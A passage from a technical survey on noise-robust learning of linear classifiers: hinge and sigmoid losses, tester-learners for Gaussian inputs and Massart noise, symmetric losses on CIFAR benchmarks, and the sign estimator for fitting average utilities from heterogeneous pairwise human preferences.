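The proof relies on each input having many clean neighbours. For any candidate w, a substantial share of the clean examples have nearly the same margin as a given clean example. If the minimiser w misclassified that example, its neighbours would also have small or negative margins, so the hinge loss would give each of them full weight. Together they would pull w towards the true halfspace more strongly than the corrupted examples could pull it away, so w would not be a minimiser. The earlier lower bounds for convex losses relied on sparse,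 distant inputs with great leverage, which the cluster condition excludes from the clean data. To limit the influence of distant inputs that the adversary inserts, the algorithm first weights each example between 0 and 1 so that the weighted variance is small in every relevant direction. An adversary who changes only labels can't insert such inputs, so a simpler algorithm is enough.

If the true halfspace uses only s of the d features, the learner constrains the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most √s. The number of examples needed then grows like s²·log⁵d, whereas earlier methods of this type needed at least order d.

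The theorem's conditions are demanding. At ε = 1%, the margin must be at least 45 times a cluster's largest standard deviation. The theorem tolerates a noise rate of only 2⁻²⁸, about one example in 270 million. Zeng and Shen say that more careful constants would raise this to 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, which is 0.05% for two. So the theorem supports using the hinge loss when the classes form tight, well-separated clusters, but not when inputs fill the space near the boundary, as Gaussian inputs do.

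### Testing the inputs

A learner who can't be sure that the inputs are well-behaved might try to test them first. But a finite sample can't establish that a distribution in 100 dimensions is Gaussian, and checking all its two-dimensional projections separately would take too long. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's model of testable learning asks for less. A tester-learner receives a labelled sample and either rejects it or returns a classifier, subject to two requirements:

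- Soundness: whatever the distribution, if the algorithm accepts, the classifier meets the promised error bound with high probability.
- Completeness: if the inputs really come from the target distribution, such as a Gaussian, the algorithm accepts with high probability.

The algorithm may accept non-Gaussian data as long as its answer is good, so it has to test only the properties that the proof uses. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* tests the properties used in the stationary-point lemma, and its algorithm was the first of this kind to run in fully polynomial time. The algorithm first checks that the second moments are close to those of the target distribution, then runs gradient descent on the smoothed ramp to get a list of candidate vectors. The remaining tests examine the inputs around each candidate w.

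The proof requires the strip |⟨w, x⟩| ≤ σ/2 to contain enough inputs in the helpful rectangles and not too many in the harmful ones. The learner has w, so it can easily test the strip by counting the inputs inside, but the rectangles also depend on the unknown direction v from w towards w\*.

Comparing the low-degree moments of a sample with those of the target distribution checks all directions at once. If they all match closely enough, every region cut out by a few halfspaces has nearly the right mass. In polynomial time, however, this test is accurate only to within a constant, which is too coarse for small regions. For Gaussian inputs and σ = 0.05, the strip contains 2% of the data, and the part of it with |⟨v, x⟩| between 0.5 and 1 contains 0.6%. An accuracy of ten percentage points is nearly useless for checking a mass of 0.6%. But the same region holds 30% of the inputs within the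 strip, and ten points is accurate enough to check that. The algorithm therefore tests the moments of the inputs inside the strip and multiplies the resulting fractions by the strip's measured mass.

These tests show that a candidate with a small gradient is at a small angle θ from w\* or −w\*, provided opt is small relative to σ. On an unknown marginal, a small angle does not guarantee small disagreement. For a Gaussian target, the algorithm cuts the space into slices of thickness θ parallel to the boundary of w. It checks that each slice holds at most a 2θ fraction of the data and that the inputs in it have roughly the right second moments along the boundary. In the i-th slice from the boundary, w and w\* can disagree only on inputs whose component parallel to the boundary has length at least about i. By Chebyshev's inequality, these inputs make up at most an O(1/i²) fraction of the slice.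 The sum of 1/i² is finite, so the total disagreement is O(θ).

If the algorithm accepts, the error is at most O(opt) + ε for a Gaussian target distribution. For other strongly log-concave targets, whose densities are a Gaussian times a log-concave function, the bound is Õ(opt) + ε and the running time is slightly more than polynomial. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* later used a single test that accepts a broad family of marginals, and the 2024 paper on general halfspaces extended testing to shifted boundaries under Gaussian inputs.

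Acceptance also gives a lower bound on opt. If the guarantee is err(w) ≤ C·opt + ε and the measured error is 6%, no halfspace has an error below (6% − ε)/C. Without a certificate, a high error could come from either bad labels or a bad stationary point.

The simplest of these tests are useful even without the full guarantee. If the inputs are roughly Gaussian after whitening, the strip |⟨w, x⟩| ≤ σ/2 should contain a fraction of about 0.4σ of them. At σ = 0.1, the four corners and the two-point trap both fail this test because their strips are empty. The second moments of the inputs in the strip should be close to 1 in every direction along the boundary. A much larger value suggests that distant inputs have too much leverage.

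The test can fail even when the classifier is good. When two clusters are widely separated, the strip around a perfect boundary is empty, so the tester rejects data on which the hinge loss would have succeeded.

### Testing the noise

The same 2023 algorithm is guaranteed to achieve error at most opt + ε only if the labels follow the Massart noise model. Goel, Klivans and colleagues removed this condition in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025). Their algorithm accepts when the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart with a bound η below 1/2. Whenever it accepts, its halfspace has error at most opt + ε, even if an adversary chose the labels.

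No one can test directly whether labels flip at random, because that would require estimating the average label at each x, and the same x never appears twice. Goel and colleagues instead test whether another halfspace could do much better than the learned one. Let w be the learned vector and u any other. Where the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

err(w) − err(u) = 2·err(w)·Pr[h_u(x) ≠ h_w(x) | h_w is wrong] − Pr[h_u(x) ≠ h_w(x)].

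Let θ be the angle between u and w. If flips occur uniformly at random and w is the true vector, the inputs on which w is wrong are also Gaussian, so both probabilities equal θ/π. With err(w) = 30% and θ = 18 degrees, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 10% − 10% = −4 percentage points, so u is worse than w.

The algorithm doesn't have to know that the noise is random. It only has to certify that both probabilities are close to θ/π for every u at once, first on the whole sample and then on the examples that w gets wrong. Checking each u separately would take time exponential in d. Testing moments in thin slices parallel to the boundary of w takes polynomial time and gives the probabilities up to a factor of 1 ± μ, plus a small additive error. If err(w) is at most 1/2 − c, then μ = c is accurate enough, because

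(1 − 2c)(1 + c) − (1 − c) = −2c²

is negative.

Massart noise needs a different test because its flips can depend on x, in which case the wrongly labelled inputs are not Gaussian. Goel and colleagues check only that certain moments in each slice are not too large. A sample that passes this test still passes after an adversary removes some of its points. The running time is (d/ε) raised to a power that is polynomial in 1/c, so it increases quickly as the noise rate approaches one half.

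A learner can save work by running this test first and using the much slower methods for opt + ε only if the test rejects.

The test cannot be extended to noise of exactly one half. If every label is a fair coin flip, learning is trivial because every classifier has an error of 50%. But certifying that no halfspace does better takes more than polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions, and at least d^(Ω(1/ε²)) for statistical-query algorithms. An efficient test that accepted coin flips would also accept the hard cases for adversarial noise described earlier, which look like coin flips, and would falsely certify that no halfspace beats chance when one does slightly better.

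No test on the training sample can certify performance on inputs from a different source, because all the guarantees concern the distribution that produced the sample. In a related line of work, testable learning with distribution shift, the learner also receives unlabelled inputs from the new source and can reject if they differ too much from the training inputs.

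## Smoothed zero-one losses on real data

In experiments, smoothed zero-one losses help most when the data contain outliers or many random label errors. On clean data they range from slightly better than the usual convex losses to far worse. Most of these experiments use random noise, and the sigmoid loss tolerates random noise for a different reason than it tolerates adversarial noise.

### Why random flips leave the minimiser in place

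Recall that uniform random flips leave every stationary point of the sigmoid objective in place. The minimiser of any symmetric loss is equally stable. A loss φ of the margin z is symmetric if φ(z) + φ(−z) equals the same constant c for every z, and for the sigmoid and the ramp c = 1. If every label flips with probability η, the expected loss of an example with clean margin z becomes

(1 − η)·φ(z) + η·φ(−z) = (1 − 2η)·φ(z) + η·c.

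The noise only rescales and shifts the average sigmoid loss. With η = 30%, two classifiers with clean losses of 0.05 and 0.10 have noisy losses of 0.32 and 0.34. The better classifier still has the lower loss, but the gap is 40% of its former size, so the learner needs about six times as many examples to detect it.

The only convex losses that are symmetric are straight lines. Symmetry means φ(z) = c − φ(−z) for some constant c, so a convex φ must also be concave. A straight line that is bounded below is flat, so a convex symmetric loss has no lower bound unless it is constant. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes that the unhinged loss, which is such a line, avoids Long and Servedio's negative result because it has no lower bound.

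Symmetry does not protect a loss against an adversary. The unhinged loss and a very narrow sigmoid are both symmetric, but the unhinged loss is vulnerable to far-point noise and the narrow sigmoid to the thin-strip trap.

If the flip probability varies with the input, symmetry gives a weaker guarantee. Let ρ be the lowest clean loss in the class and η_max < 1/2 the highest flip probability. The noisy objective weights each example's clean loss by 1 − 2η(x), which lies between 1 − 2η_max and 1. Its minimiser therefore has a clean loss of at most

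ρ/(1 − 2η_max),

a bound that *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves for any number of classes. For Gaussian inputs, σ = 0.1 and η_max = 30%, ρ is 0.055 and the bound is 0.14. Each mistake costs at least ½, so the error is at most 28%. The bound needs no assumption on the inputs, but it is much looser than the earlier Massart result for well-behaved ones. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that a steep enough sigmoid tolerates such noise fully if some classifier makes no mistakes on the clean data.

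### Linear classifiers on small data sets

Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, tested several ways to minimise the number of mistakes a linear classifier makes. Their fastest method starts from the solution of a support vector machine and minimises a sigmoid loss at three widths, each a tenth of the one before. After each descent, it tries changing one weight at a time by fixed steps to look for a better point beyond the local minimum.

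They used seven public data sets and added 10% noise points, all with the same label, drawn uniformly from a box twice as wide as the data in every direction. With six features, only one noise point in 64 falls within the range of the original data, so nearly all are outliers. This noise adds new inputs, so it differs from the label noise in the theorems. The table gives the error on held-out data.

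| Data set | Examples | Features | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Smoothed zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 683 | 10 | 8.4% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Liver | 345 | 6 | 42.6% | 45.3% | 40.9% |
| Cmc | 1,473 | 9 | 35.5% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| Heart | 270 | 13 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Indian | 583 | 10 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 26.4% |
| Pima | 768 | 8 | 28.6% | 28.8% | 25.7% |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 28.3% | 28.1% | 27.7% |

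The smoothed loss has the lowest error on five of the seven data sets, but its lead over the better convex method is always smaller than the reported spread of the results.

Without added noise, the smoothed loss made fewer mistakes on the training data than either convex method in six of the seven cases and tied in the other. On Liver, for example, it made 89 mistakes, while both convex methods made 99. But on held-out data, Nguyen and Sanner found that it did only about as well as the convex methods. With a few hundred examples, some of its advantage in training probably comes from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

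Later work on linear classifiers reached similar results. *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (2019) reports test accuracy comparable to that of standard methods. In *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) found that their method, which trains directly on the zero-one loss, performed comparably to a linear support vector machine.

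### Neural networks

The theorems about halfspaces do not cover neural networks. A network's scores are not linear in its weights, so even a convex loss gives a non-convex training problem. The experiments below are separate evidence about a related loss.

Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026), in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections*, smooth the zero-one loss over a whole batch of examples at once. For each class, the network gives every image i in the batch a score x_i. The method turns these scores into outputs

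y_i = x_i/τ − b, cut off below at 0 and above at 1,

and chooses b so that the outputs add up to k, the expected number of images of that class. The loss is half the squared distance between the outputs and the correct 0/1 labels. The set of vectors with entries between 0 and 1 that add up to k is a hypersimplex, hence the name.

Suppose three images score 0.1, 1.6 and 1.0, and k = 1. With τ = 1 the outputs are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. With τ = 0.5 they are 0, 1 and 0. If only the third image belongs to the class, the outputs at τ = 0.5 are wrong, but small changes in the scores do not alter them, so the gradient is zero. As with the ramp, a sharper approximation provides less information about how to improve.

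Gomez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with five random seeds for each setting. On CIFAR-10, their loss reached 89.2% accuracy with batches of 128 images, compared with 88.9% for cross-entropy, the multi-class logistic loss. With batches of 8,192, the accuracies were 86.5% and 85.4%. The gains on Fashion-MNIST were between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points. Gomez and colleagues added no label noise, so these gains are not evidence of robustness to wrong labels. They attribute the gains to the constraint on the outputs, which acts as a regulariser when batches are large.

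For label noise, the loss closest to the sigmoid loss is 1 − p_y, known as the mean absolute error (MAE), where p_y is the probability the network gives the labelled class. With two classes, it is exactly a sigmoid of the margin, without the division by ‖w‖. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, compared MAE with cross-entropy, a multi-class unhinged loss and α-MAE, their own weighted combination of the unhinged loss and MAE. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Uniform noise replaces a label with a random other class, while class-dependent noise makes confusions between similar classes more likely.

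| Data | Loss | Clean | Uniform 40% | Uniform 80% | Class-dependent 20% | Class-dependent 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 85.8 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 88.8 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 84.5 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unhinged | 93.0 | 86.2 | 50.5 | 88.5 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 90.1 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 | 63.7 | 45.5 |
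| CIFAR-100 | MAE | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unhinged | 74.7 | 59.9 | 21.0 | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 68.3 | 42.0 |

On CIFAR-10, MAE beats cross-entropy by 15 points at both levels of uniform noise, which is consistent with the symmetry argument. It does worse than cross-entropy on clean data and under class-dependent noise, where symmetry guarantees robustness only under further conditions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, MAE hardly learns.

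### Why cross-entropy often does as well or better

The failure on CIFAR-100 comes largely from small gradients. Cross-entropy is −ln p_y, so the gradient of 1 − p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 1/C, where C is the number of classes. MAE therefore starts with about half the gradient of cross-entropy for two classes, a tenth for ten classes, and a hundredth for 100 classes. Lemire Paquin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every loss, so the steps with MAE were very short. A higher rate could offset the small gradients at the start, but examples that the network gets badly wrong would still have almost no influence.

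The unhinged loss is symmetric, but its gradient doesn't shrink, and it reaches 74.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. This result counts against the 2021 paper *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, which attributes underfitting to the symmetry condition, a condition most convex losses don't satisfy. α-MAE, which multiplies the MAE term by C and adds the unhinged loss, also avoids underfitting.

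Small gradients matter less for a model that already gives the right answer a high probability p. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares two losses for fine-tuning language models, −p, which differs from MAE only by a constant, and the usual −ln p, across eight base models and 27 benchmarks. −p did better where the model was already strong at the task, −ln p did better where it was weak, and neither was consistently better in between.

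Another reason is that a flexible network may nearly meet the condition under which calibrated losses lead to the best classifier. Under 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, an image keeps its correct label with probability 60%, and each wrong label has probability 4.4%. A network that learned these probabilities exactly would still predict the correct class. Accuracy with cross-entropy falls to 69.7% because each training image has just one label, which the network can memorise. This is overfitting to a finite sample, whereas a convex loss on a halfspace can fail even with unlimited data.

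Training with cross-entropy also produces probability estimates, unlike training with the sigmoid loss. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that the score that minimizes the expected sigmoid loss is as extreme as possible in the direction of the more likely label, whether that label has probability 51% or 99%.

### The sign estimator

Developers who train language models on human feedback show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a utility function to these choices. People's utilities differ, and a common aim is to recover their average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) showed that minimizing the logistic loss can get even the direction of this average wrong, and that minimizing the zero-one loss recovers the direction if preferences are distributed symmetrically.

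Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers. A person with utility vector β prefers the first answer with probability S₁(⟨β, x⟩), where S₁ is the sigmoid of width 1. Each choice comes from a random person, so the data follow

Pr[first answer preferred | x] = E_β[S₁(⟨β, x⟩)].

The usual method fits a single curve S₁(⟨w, x⟩). It is misspecified, because an average of different logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. For standard Gaussian x, Aouad and colleagues show that the fitted w points along

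E_β[ω(β)·β], where ω(β) = E_x[S₁′(⟨β, x⟩)].

The weight ω(β) is small when β is long, so people with strong preferences count for less.

In one example, half the people have β = (2, −1) and half have β = (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). The logistic fit gives the two groups weights of 0.141 and 0.207, so it points 13 degrees away from the average. On Gaussian x, it ranks 7% of pairs in the wrong order.

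The zero-one loss avoids this error if the distribution of β is symmetric about its mean β̄. Pair each person β̄ + u with a mirror image β̄ − u, and write t = ⟨β̄, x⟩ and e = ⟨u, x⟩. If t is positive, then

S₁(t + e) + S₁(t − e) > S₁(e) + S₁(−e) = 1,

so on average the pair chooses the first answer more than half the time. The majority choice therefore always agrees with the average utility, and the halfspace with weight vector β̄ has the lowest expected zero-one loss. This resembles strong Massart noise, since each label is more likely right than wrong but close to a coin flip near the boundary. A more flexible utility function doesn't necessarily repair the logistic fit, because it must still score a pair by the difference between two utilities, and the log-odds of a mixed population need not have that form.

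In practice, Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with 2·S₁(λt) − 1. They start with λ = 1 and multiply it repeatedly by 1.02 until it reaches 15, which narrows the sigmoid's width from 1 to about 0.07 for a weight vector of length 1. They prove that the angle between the estimate and β̄ shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the angle takes eight times the data. The proof applies to an exact minimiser of the zero-one loss on the sample, not to the gradient method they run.

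Aouad and colleagues simulated people with 200 "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They took 43,834 pairs of responses from a corpus of conversations released by Anthropic, and prompted GPT-4o-mini with each twin's survey summary to get the probability that the twin would prefer one response to the other. They then fitted a utility vector with 2,880 entries to each twin, treated these vectors as the truth, and drew noisy choices from them. The twins' preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

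| Variance of preferences | Angle from the average, logistic | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs ranked wrongly, logistic | Pairs ranked wrongly, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 66° | 43° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 71° | 47° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts people into groups and fits a utility to each group, even though that method uses information about who made which choice.

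Disagreement between people may not explain the whole improvement. The gap in angle grows only from 22 to 25 degrees when the variance rises twelvefold, and the two methods also used different learning rates. The logistic model would be correct in a control where all twins had the same preferences, so such a control would separate the two effects. A later conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback and again reports more accurate predictions than the standard method.

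The symmetry assumption matters more than the choice of loss. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer an option, with a utility of 1, and the rest strongly dislike it. If the rest have a utility of −10, the average utility is −2.3, but people choose the option 51.2% of the time. The logistic fit therefore gives it a positive utility. The sign estimator makes the same mistake because it follows the majority. A population in which everyone has a utility of 0.047 would produce the same choices, so no loss function can distinguish the two populations from these choices alone.

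*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) therefore argues for collecting richer responses than a choice between two answers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time a person takes to decide, since people with strong preferences tend to answer faster. In the example, response times would reveal the 30% who dislike the option. The method recovers the average without assuming symmetry, but it relies on a particular model of how people decide and assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. Standard preference data sets do not yet record response times.
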